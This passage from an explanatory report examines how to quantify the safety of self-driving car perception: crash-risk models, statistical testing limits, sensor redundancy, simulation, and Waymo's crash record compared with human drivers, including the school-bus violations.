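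Whether missed detections lead to a crash depends on the situation. Missing a car that is pulling away does no harm. For a stationary object, the deceleration needed to stop in time is *v*²/2*d*, where *v* is the speed and *d* is the distance at which braking begins. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car that starts braking 40 metres away needs 2.4 metres per second squared, which is moderate braking. At 15 metres it needs 6.4, which is an emergency stop, and at 10 metres it needs 9.6, which is about the limit of good tyres on a dry road. The car travels from 40 metres away to 10 in just over two seconds, so missing the object for that long can turn a moderate stop into a probable crash.

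Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, propose to grade errors in this way. They rate a missed object by the hardest braking it would require, and a persistent phantom object by how much speed the car loses because of it. Two detectors that miss the same number of objects could then get very different grades. Someone still has to choose the grade at which a miss counts as a failure. Berk (2017) expresses the safety target for a sensor as an acceptable rate of safety-relevant errors over time, and leaves the analyst to decide which errors are relevant.

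The risk depends on whether the misses are independent, as in the earlier example of a car that brakes on either of two successive frames. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of a detector that is right in 99 percent of frames, processes 20 frames a second, and causes a crash only if it misses an obstacle for a full second. The probability of a crash is 0.01^20, or 1 in 10^40, if the misses are independent, and 1 in 100 if one cause hides the obstacle for the whole second.

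### A crash every 25 minutes

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, worked through the whole chain with real data. MTBF is the mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision that causes severe or fatal injuries. The researchers came from Intel and Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model multiplies the rate of dangerous misses by the share of time in which a miss would cause a collision, and adds up the results for different speeds:

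*λ* = Σ *p*ᵢ × *λ*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of driving time in speed range *i*, *λ*ᵢ is the rate of severe misses in that range, and *s*ᵢ is the share of time in that range when traffic is dangerous. The mean time between failures is 1/*λ*.

The traffic data came from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. Oboril and colleagues called a situation dangerous if the car in front was braking or if the following car would hit it in less than five seconds.

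| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time with dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Multiplying across and adding the products gives 19.9 percent, so about one severe miss in five would end in a collision. The paper gives this factor as 0.176 in one place, but that is the value for the middle speed range alone, and its later results use 0.199.

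To measure misses, the team ran a lidar detector called PointPillars on public recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft, with 25,200 frames covering 5,040 seconds. They found three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. Those 17 frames in 5,040 seconds make 12.1 errors per hour, but the paper gives the rate as 12.1 per second, which would mean more than two collisions every second. With the hourly rate, the model predicts a severe collision about every 1,523 seconds, or 25 minutes.

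German drivers do much better. In 2019 they had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres of motorway driving. At an average of 100 kilometres an hour, that is about one every 130,000 hours of driving. Oboril and colleagues round this to 100,000 hours, about 236,000 times as long as the 25 minutes.

No company would put such a car on the road, and the result is not an estimate for any car in use. Oboril and colleagues used PointPillars, an academic detector that finds around 90 percent of objects with a single sensor, only to illustrate their method. They had no public motorway recordings that were large enough, so they combined misses from one kind of road with traffic from another. To judge severity, they assumed the worst case, in which every missed vehicle was standing still and the car was driving at the speed limit.

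The model treats every frame as a new situation, which its makers acknowledge as a weakness. Counting the three misses instead of their 17 frames raises the time between collisions from 25 minutes to 2.3 hours. Neither count is quite right, because one long miss is more dangerous than several short ones. With only three events, the true rate of such misses could plausibly be from a quarter to two and a half times the observed rate, but even the lowest of these rates would leave the detector far short of 100,000 hours.

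The same model can be applied to a claim of 0.001 percent. PointPillars had a severe miss in 0.067 percent of frames. At the same five frames a second, a detector with a severe miss in only 0.001 percent of frames would have 0.18 of them an hour, and the model would predict a severe collision every 28 hours. At 20 frames a second it would predict one every 7 hours, although the car might be no more dangerous. To reach one severe collision every 100,000 hours at five frames a second, the detector could have a severe miss in only 1 frame in 360 million.

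### Lala's limit for a missed person

In *Autonomous Vehicles*, a talk on safety benchmarks for perception, Lala (2021) reaches a similarly strict requirement with a shorter calculation. He starts from the US death rate in 2020, which he gives as 5.5 deaths in 10 million hours of driving, and asks how often perception may mistake a person for something harmless, such as a plastic bag. In easy conditions, such as a motorway in daylight, he assumes 10 safety-critical decisions an hour, so the permitted rate of false negatives is 5.5 in 100 million decisions. In hard conditions, such as city traffic at night or in snow, he assumes 100 decisions an hour, which reduces the permitted rate to 5.5 in a billion.

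The number of decisions is a guess, and Lala thinks the true interval between decisions is probably a few seconds in difficult driving. The table shows how the answer changes. The last column gives the death rate, as a multiple of the human rate, for a system that fails in 0.001 percent of decisions.

| Critical decisions per hour | Permitted false negatives | Deaths at 0.001 percent, relative to human drivers |
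|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.8 million | 18 times |
| 10 (Lala, easy conditions) | 1 in 18 million | 180 times |
| 100 (Lala, hard conditions) | 1 in 180 million | 1,800 times |
| 1,200 (every 3 seconds) | 1 in 2.2 billion | 22,000 times |
| 108,000 (every frame, at 30 a second) | 1 in 200 billion | 2 million times |

The permitted number of fatal errors per hour is the same in every row, but the per-decision rate changes because the analyst divides that number by a different guess at how many critical decisions occur per hour. On these assumptions, a rate of 0.001 percent would equal human performance if a critical decision came only once every 18 hours.

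Two other assumptions skew the estimate in opposite directions. Lala attributes every human-caused death to a failure of perception. If perception caused only half of them, the machine's limit would have to be twice as strict. He also treats every false negative as fatal, which is far too pessimistic. The system may recognise the person a few frames later, the person may step back, or the car may hit them at low speed. If 1 false negative in 1,800 killed someone, a rate of 0.001 percent would match human drivers even at 100 decisions an hour. Without data on how often a miss leads to harm, the estimate is more useful for showing the scale of the problem than for setting a target. Lala calls a false negative rate of 0.01 to 0.1 percent excellent for most learned systems, but it would be good enough for driving only under the most generous assumptions.

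### More hours than anyone can drive

Engineers met this problem in aircraft and other critical systems long before self-driving cars. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements for less than one failure in a billion hours prompted their earlier work. By the rule of three, showing such a low rate at 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once.

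Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids this. They also concluded that reliability growth models, which project future failures from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults, do not remove the need for excessive testing. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini found that ultrahigh dependability requirements often lie at or beyond the state of the art, more often because nobody can demonstrate that a product meets them than because nobody can build it.

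A different statistical approach is only slightly more reassuring. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, then after *t* hours without a failure, the probability of going another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A car that has driven 100,000 hours without a severe crash therefore has only a 50 percent chance of driving another 100,000 hours without one. To raise that chance to 99 percent, the car would first have to drive 9.9 million hours without a severe crash.

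Self-driving cars are easier to test than aircraft computers because the human standard they have to meet is lower. Showing that their death rate is no higher than Lala's figure for human drivers takes about 5.5 million hours of driving without a death. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would need about 18 months, which a large company can manage. The same fleet would need about 150 years to show that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. A single death would lengthen either test, and a major software update could mean starting it again.

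Gottschalk and colleagues calculated what the same proof would take with recorded images labelled by people. In Germany in 2019, about one person died for every 250 million kilometres driven. At one image every 10 metres, that distance gives 25 billion images. Statistical confidence requires three times as many, and requiring the machine to be ten times safer multiplies the number by ten. If perception may account for only half of the permitted risk, the number doubles to 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros at the lowest rate the paper considers, a third of Germany's economic output that year. The least favourable assumptions give 23,000 trillion images and a cost of about 518,000 trillion euros, though the paper's text omits a zero from the cost.

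Even the favourable case is impractical, partly because Gottschalk and colleagues insist on labelling every image, including those of empty road. They do so because driver-assistance systems have caused fatal crashes in situations that people would not have considered critical. A less demanding test could label only the images around hard braking or disagreements between sensors, but it would have to assume that errors elsewhere do no harm. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the number of images needed by a factor of about a hundred.

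### Cameras on one side, radar and lidar on the other

Redundancy means giving two or more systems the same task so that the car fails only if all of them do. Mobileye has argued for a car with two separate perception systems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, each of which the company can validate on its own. Suppose that each system misses a dangerous obstacle in 1 encounter in 100,000. If their failures are independent, both miss it in 1 encounter in 10 billion. The company would then have to test each system on only about 369,000 encounters without a miss, instead of testing the pair on 30 billion.

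The result changes greatly if a few failures have a common cause, meaning one condition that makes both systems fail together. If 1 percent of each system's failures are of this kind, both miss the obstacle in about 1 encounter in 10 million, a thousand times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. Gottschalk and colleagues give the general formula. If each system fails with a small probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, the probability that both fail is approximately

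*ρp* + *p*²

The second term is the independent result. When *p* is 1 in 100,000, the two terms are equal if the correlation is also about 1 in 100,000. If the correlation is larger, shared failures dominate, and making each system ten times better makes the pair only about ten times better instead of a hundred.

Using different sensors does not guarantee such a low correlation, because the same weather can affect both. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that daylight affects a camera but should not affect lidar, and they reasonably expect the remaining errors to be nearly independent for a given weather and scene. But suppose that fog is present in 1 percent of encounters, that each system misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 in fog, and that neither ever misses one in clear air. Each then has an average miss rate of 1 in 100,000. Even if their errors in fog are completely independent, both miss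 the same obstacle in 1 foggy encounter in a million. Overall, that is 1 encounter in 100 million, which is 100 times the rate found by multiplying their average miss rates.

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured how strongly the errors of neural networks are correlated. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or to classify tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using a different network design or different starting values hardly changed it. When failures are rare and the correlation is 0.6, adding a second network removes only about 40 percent of the failures.

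Some methods reduced the correlation further. When training penalised shared mistakes heavily, the correlation between two networks fell below 0.3, but their average accuracy dropped from 91 to about 72 percent. Showing each of five networks a three-dimensional digit from a different angle worked better, giving an average correlation of about 0.25 without any special training. This supports the case for using sensors that capture different information, though 0.25 is still far too high to justify multiplying their error rates.

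These experiments are only weak evidence about cars. The networks were small, were wrong on roughly 10 to 35 percent of the images, and didn't use radar or lidar. A car's sensors differ physically from one another and may share fewer errors. But very rare failures may be the ones where something unusual, such as an overturned lorry or dense spray, makes every sensor fail.

A company could try to measure the correlation, but Gottschalk and colleagues show that demonstrating a correlation low enough for the full benefit takes about as many trials as testing the pair directly. For two systems that each fail in 1 of 100,000 encounters, that is again about 30 billion encounters. Butler and Finelli likewise argued that no practical experiment could justify assuming that versions of safety software written by separate teams fail independently at such low rates. A larger correlation is easier to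 measure, and ruling out a value above 0.01 would be useful, but it would only show that the pair is about a hundred times better than one system alone.

Two failure rates per hour can't be multiplied the way two probabilities per encounter can, because how often failures overlap depends on how long they last. If each system fails at random *λ* times an hour for *d* hours at a time, both are down together about 2*λ*²*d* times an hour. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours will overlap about once in 1.8 billion hours if each failure lasts a second, and about once in 30 million hours if each lasts a minute.

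Redundancy also increases false positives, because a car that brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle will brake for phantom obstacles from both. Oboril and colleagues calculated that on a motorway at 130 kilometres an hour, a phantom that causes one second of hard braking leads to a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away. They therefore considered phantoms less important than misses in their motorway model. The balance could be different in dense traffic at other speeds, and a car that often brakes for nothing is of little use even if it causes no collisions.

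A safety monitor is a cheaper second system that checks for signs that perception has gone wrong and then slows or stops the car. It does not perceive the road independently. According to Ferreira and colleagues, such a monitor cannot rely on the network's confidence score alone, because networks can be wrong with high confidence. It also cannot stop the car for everything a laser detects, because the car would hardly move. A monitor that uses the same camera as the detector may fail in the same fog.

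### Testing the parts separately

Component-level analysis divides crash risk into factors that testers can measure separately, as Oboril and colleagues did with misses and traffic. Vaicenavicius and colleagues analyse a simpler case, in which a car drives at a constant speed along a straight road and has to stop for stationary objects. The expected number of collisions per kilometre is the number of objects per kilometre multiplied by the probability of hitting each one. If testers show that the road has fewer than one object per 100 kilometres and that the car fails to stop for fewer than 1 in 1,000 objects, the expected rate is below one collision per 100,000 kilometres.

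The chances of being wrong about each factor add up, so a tester who is 95 percent confident of each factor can be at least 90 percent confident of the product. The method assumes the worst case for how errors in different frames are related, so the frames need not be independent. The probability of a collision is then at most the probability of a miss in any single frame in which braking would still have helped, and the car's other chances to see the object do not lower this bound.

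Testing the perception system and counting objects on the road separately can take much less driving than a direct test for collisions. For a limit of one collision per million kilometres, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that a tester would need 15,922 trials of the perception system and about 26,500 kilometres of driving to count objects. These figures are for 90 percent confidence and assume that both true values are half their limits. A direct test at the same confidence would take about 2.3 million kilometres without a collision.

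If an object appears once in 2,000 kilometres, as the example assumes, a car would have to drive about 32 million kilometres to meet 15,922 of them. That is far more than the direct test requires, so most of the saving depends on staging the encounters, for instance by putting boxes and tyres on a test track. As with planted defects in a factory, the result then depends on whether the staged objects are as hard to see as real ones. The test also doesn't measure how often the car misses objects the tester did not think to include, such as a dark mattress on wet asphalt.

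Vaicenavicius and colleagues intend their example as an illustration and acknowledge its limits. In their model, unnecessary braking is harmless, nothing else moves, and the car never turns. In real traffic, crashes may come mainly from rare combinations of conditions. Engineers who understand how a system works can sometimes predict these combinations and test for them. Vaicenavicius and colleagues concede that brute-force testing may be the only option for systems that nobody understands in detail, which include most neural networks.

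Oboril and colleagues' model also assumes that misses and dangerous traffic are independent. Heavy rain could easily violate this assumption, because it makes objects harder to detect and may also make the car in front brake more often. Suppose rain falls 10 percent of the time, all severe misses happen in rain, and traffic is dangerous 40 percent of the time in rain but 17.7 percent otherwise. The average share of dangerous traffic is still 19.9 percent, but the true collision rate is twice the model's estimate. An error of this size would matter much less than the uncertainty about the misses themselves. Testers can also reduce it by analyzing each kind of weather separately, if they have enough data for each.

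### Making rare crashes common in a simulator

A simulator can run a dangerous situation thousands of times without risk, but ordinary simulation needs as many trials as any other test. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 1 percent of its value takes 10 billion runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy used importance sampling to reduce that number. They made the simulated perception system fail more often than the real one, then corrected the estimate for the difference.

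They simulated a car following 15 metres behind another at 70 kilometres an hour until the one in front brakes sharply. They ran the detector on real photographs from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, because simulated pictures look different from real ones. They then trained a small neural network to predict how likely the detector was to detect each vehicle, given the vehicle's type, position and orientation, and how much of it was hidden. In the simulator, this network replaced the detector. It gave the probability of a detection at each time step, and the program used that probability to draw at random whether the car detected the vehicle ahead.

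The car never crashed in 10,000 ordinary runs. By the rule of three, this shows only that the probability of a crash is below about 0.03 percent. Innes and Ramamoorthy then let the program learn, over ten rounds of 100 runs, when to make misses more likely. It left the probability of detection almost unchanged while the cars were far apart, and lowered it as they approached the distance at which braking became essential. The car crashed in 52 of the final 100 runs.

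Each crash then received a weight to correct for the artificial misses. The weight is the run's probability under the original error rates divided by its probability under the altered ones. For example, if the program raises the chance of a miss in some frame from 1 percent to 50 percent, a miss in that frame multiplies the weight by 0.02. The average weight over all runs, counting runs without a crash as zero, estimates the true probability of a crash. The result was about 5 in 10^15, or one crash in 200 trillion such situations, with a standard error of 3.8 in 10^15.

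The method can also go badly wrong without any obvious sign. When Innes and Ramamoorthy set the probability of every detection to 50 percent, the car crashed in 77 of 100 runs, but the estimated crash probability was 2.6 in 10^48, with a standard error of less than a fifth of that. If the other estimate is right, this is too low by some 33 orders of magnitude. Hardly any of these crashes were the kind that would actually happen, in which detection is accurate until the last moments. A small standard error therefore doesn't prove that the simulation has found the most likely way to crash.

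Even a correct calculation applies only to the simulated errors. The network that stood in for the detector did not account for weather, time of day or reflections, and it could not produce phantom objects, as Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge. It also predicted misses only moderately well, with an AUC (the ranking measure from the test of face examiners) of 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5. The 37,498 labelled vehicles it was trained on are enough to check probabilities of perhaps 1 in 1,000, but too few to check a probability of 5 in 10^15 directly.

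The most doubtful step is drawing each frame's result at random, independently of the other frames. A crash in this simulation requires a long series of misses, and the estimate is so small because the program multiplies their probabilities. If one vehicle in a million had a shape or colour that the detector never recognised, the car would crash into about one vehicle in a million in this situation. That is 200 million times the estimate, yet the average error rate per frame would hardly change. There is some evidence that real misses come in runs. In the Lyft recordings, with a different detector, the 17 missed frames formed only three runs, which lasted more than a second on average.

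## Waymo's crash record and the human driver

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven enough miles to count real crashes instead of simulating them. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crash rate with that of local human drivers, who by most counts already crash on less than 0.001 percent of miles.

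### How often people crash

A Gizmodo article calculates that American drivers avoid crashes 99.999819 percent of the time, measured in miles. It divides 5,250,837 crashes by nearly three trillion miles, using data that it dates to 2021 and credits to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. That is 1.81 crashes per million miles, or a crash on 0.000181 percent of miles. A machine that crashed on 0.001 percent of miles would have 10 crashes per million, about 5.5 times as many. Decimals like these are easy to get wrong. The article later gives the target for self-driving cars as 99.9982 percent, which would allow ten times as many crashes as human drivers have.

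The rate is plausible, since figures for 2022 that Waymo cites give 1.9 crashes per million miles, but a robotaxi fleet's record should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile. This is because a robotaxi company counts every crash its cars are in but only its own cars' miles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Police recorded 10.5 million crashed vehicles in 2022, or 3.3 per million miles. A machine that crashed on 0.001 percent of miles, or 10 times per million miles, would therefore crash about three times as often as human drivers.

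People also leave around half of their crashes unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of the US car insurers. If the true human rate is therefore about 6.6 crashes per million miles, the same machine's rate would be only 1.5 times as high.

Robotaxi companies have had to report far more than that. Until June 2025, federal rules covered almost any physical contact, however slight. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from IIHS, examined these reports for 2021 to 2024. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 64 of these to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers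 in the same areas. Comparing all 372 crashes with Gizmodo's figure of 1.81 would instead make Waymo look four times as dangerous as human drivers.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo (2026) reported in June that, over the 220 million miles its cars had driven by then, they had been in 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been. Data through the end of June put the figure at 95 percent. The counts in the table are inferred from the differences Waymo published. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact.

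| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo's cars had injury crashes on 0.00007 percent of their miles. A car that had injury crashes on 0.001 percent of its miles, or 10 per million, would have them more than twice as often as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison, who have 3.77 per million miles.

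The 95 percent figure is based on three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and classes the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would reduce the figure to 90 percent, still a large difference. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published the same kind of comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, covering 56.7 million miles. The Verge reports that those data included only two suspected serious injuries, which the company considered too few for statistical conclusions.

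Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on the type of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of those that Teoh and colleagues examined, the other vehicle ran into the Waymo.

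### How to build a human driver

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes, it also divides the recorded rate by 0.68 to account for the 32 percent that NHTSA estimates are never reported.

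Without that last correction, the human rate for injury crashes would be 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo applies no such correction to airbag crashes, where its advantage is also 82 percent, so the correction does not account for Waymo's advantage.

The choice of area matters more, as a comparison with the rates from Teoh and colleagues shows. The table gives injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, with Waymo's correction for unreported crashes removed.

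| | Waymo's human rate | Teoh and colleagues' human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two methods agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is 3.6 times as high, probably in large part because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets its cars use most. Waymo's method suits its cars better, but San Francisco accounts for about 500 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo calculates its cars avoided. If the lower San Francisco rate were right, and Waymo corrected it for unreported crashes as usual, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 71 percent.

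### An outside count

Teoh and colleagues' study is the best check on Waymo's figures, although it also relies on the company for the number of miles. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person at the wheel. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash if the car had been without expensive sensors or a famous company's name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any case where no two agreed.

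This method depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes a person would report. Of the 64 Waymo crashes they counted, they were sure of 25 and marked the other 39 as "maybe". Counting only the 25 would make Waymo's rate 88 percent lower than the human rate. The researchers consider their estimate conservative, partly because police were involved in only 68 percent of the crashes they were sure of.

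That argument leaves out the crashes the researchers excluded. Police were also involved in 16 percent of those, and the excluded group is much larger. Across all companies, these shares imply police involvement in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes. With that number, Waymo's rate would be 59 percent lower than the human rate rather than 68 percent lower. Officers may be more likely to attend a crash with no driver to talk to, so 83 is probably too high for a fair comparison.

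Results for single cities are less certain. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 35 percent lower than that of human drivers, with an uncertainty interval of about 4 to 58 percent. In Austin it was slightly higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate.

### Empty cars, old cars and remote staff

Robotaxis often drive empty, with no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in Teoh and colleagues' count, 31 were empty. Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, expects robotaxis to cause only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis for this reason. Waymo replies that its counts include people outside its cars, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the seat. The reduction in airbag deployments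 is as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty seats can explain only a small part of the difference.

Other critics object that the average human driver is too low a standard. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) summarises the argument that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested part of this argument using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars, so newer cars explain little of the gap, at least in claims. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because official mileage data do not record who was sober.

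Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and that Waymo controls what it shares. Waymo pointed to its public files of crashes and locations. The IIHS study, published six months later, answers much of Liu's objection, but nobody outside the company has measured the mileage.

People assist Waymo's cars remotely. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that a company cannot claim its car is safe without describing how much human help it gets. Waymo answered that an outside auditor had found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. Its answer did not include how often the staff intervene or how often they are wrong.

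### Too few miles to judge deaths

American drivers travel about 80 million miles for every road death. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 240 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. In a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that self-driving cars would have to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety.

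Waymo's cars have driven more than 240 million miles. By about 127 million miles, they had been in two fatal crashes, though Zipper reports that the company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and found that Waymo had one death per 63.5 million miles, a worse rate than the average American driver's.

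This calculation has the same flaw as the comparison with 1.81 crashes per million miles. The national rate is deaths divided by the miles driven by all vehicles, while Waymo's rate includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars but only the miles driven by its own cars. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers on surface streets in Waymo's cities were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's two. But with only two crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from a tenth of the human rate to two and a half times the human rate.

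At the human rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, so at most three were fatal, unless the company is still waiting for a police report. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6 percent of the time, and three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. At the latest pace of 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than eight years to reach that total, though its fleet is growing.

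### The stopped school buses

A US school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a folding arm while children get on or off, and drivers must stop for it. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for one, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company found a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation.

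Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the Austin school district that listed 19 school bus violations, five of them after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In December the company issued a recall for 3,067 vehicles, which consisted of a software update. By late January 2026 the district had documented 23 violations, some of them after the recall (Education Week, 2026).

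The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed one of them. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on the morning of 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally.

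Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), said none of these violations involved a collision, so they do not add to the company's crash rate. Even if they did, a hundred violations in 271 million miles would be 0.00004 percent of miles. Violations per stopped bus is the rate that matters to a child crossing the road, but Waymo's crash statistics do not include the number of buses its cars meet. For 23 violations to be 0.001 percent of encounters, its cars would have had to meet 2.3 million stopped buses, or one for every nine miles they have driven in Austin.

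Waymo's claim that it drives better than people around school buses may still be true. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of school bus violations in the school year, and that officials attribute the vast majority to human drivers. But there are also far more human drivers, so a fair comparison needs the number of times each group encountered a school bus.

Human drivers' violations come from many people making separate decisions, whereas Waymo's cars share their software. A software fault can therefore recur wherever one of the cars meets a stopped bus, but a good repair fixes them all at once. It is uncertain whether the recall's software update worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began examining this in November 2026 because most of the violations took place after Waymo had declared the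 update complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, although that period includes the summer holidays.

A collision near a school also has little effect on the average. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl outside an elementary school in Santa Monica at around 17 miles an hour, causing minor injuries. Under Waymo's rules, this counts as one of 183 injury crashes, with the same weight as a minor rear-end collision that leaves a passenger with a sore neck.

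### New cities, motorways and software

The published comparison covers five metropolitan areas, while Waymo operates in 15 cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The results so far are encouraging for new cities. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and Atlanta, the newest of the five areas, is at 0.81. Atlanta's rate is based on about seven crashes, so the true rate could be half or double that.

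Waymo points out that none of the five areas gets much snow, so the data contain almost no evidence about driving in it. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too little for a separate result. Its early freeway driving included a new kind of error. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that Waymo cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks in the spring of 2026. In the first case, in Phoenix in April, a car did not obey a sign that closed a ramp. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, but cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered active construction lanes in May, and the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles.

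Waymo's total also combines the results of many software versions. Koopman thinks companies should reset the count after every major update, since a bad one could make the cars dangerous overnight. At 50 million miles a quarter, this would be practical for common crashes. At the human rate, there would be about 190 injury crashes over that distance, so three months of data would be enough to detect even a moderate change. There would be 10 or 11 serious crashes, enough to detect a large increase, but only one fatal crash, so Waymo would probably replace the software long before anyone could judge it by deaths.

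### What a crash rate leaves out about perception

Waymo's crash rate measures its whole service, including perception, planning, brakes, maps, remote staff and the choice of where and when to drive. In the Austin case, the car flagged a possible school bus for a person to check, and that person gave the wrong answer. In San Antonio in late April 2026, according to Head Topics, an empty Waymo car slowed down but did not stop, and drove into a flooded section of road, although its software had detected that the water might be too deep.

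A crash by Cruise, a rival that General Motors has since closed, also shows that a car can detect an object correctly and still act wrongly. In March 2023, one of Cruise's cars hit the back of an articulated bus, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. The lidar had correctly detected the bus, but the software rejected that reading and relied on a prediction of where the back of an ordinary bus would be.

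Other drivers also affect the crash rate. Teoh and colleagues considered the Waymo car a likely or possible main contributor to only 10 of its 64 crashes, and it was stationary in 28 of the 64. A car may also fail to detect a pedestrian who steps out of the way, and that error will not appear in any crash report. Waymo's record therefore cannot be converted into a rate of missed objects. It can show that, given everything else the company does, any perception errors were rare or harmless enough to produce few injury crashes.

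### Tesla's cameras

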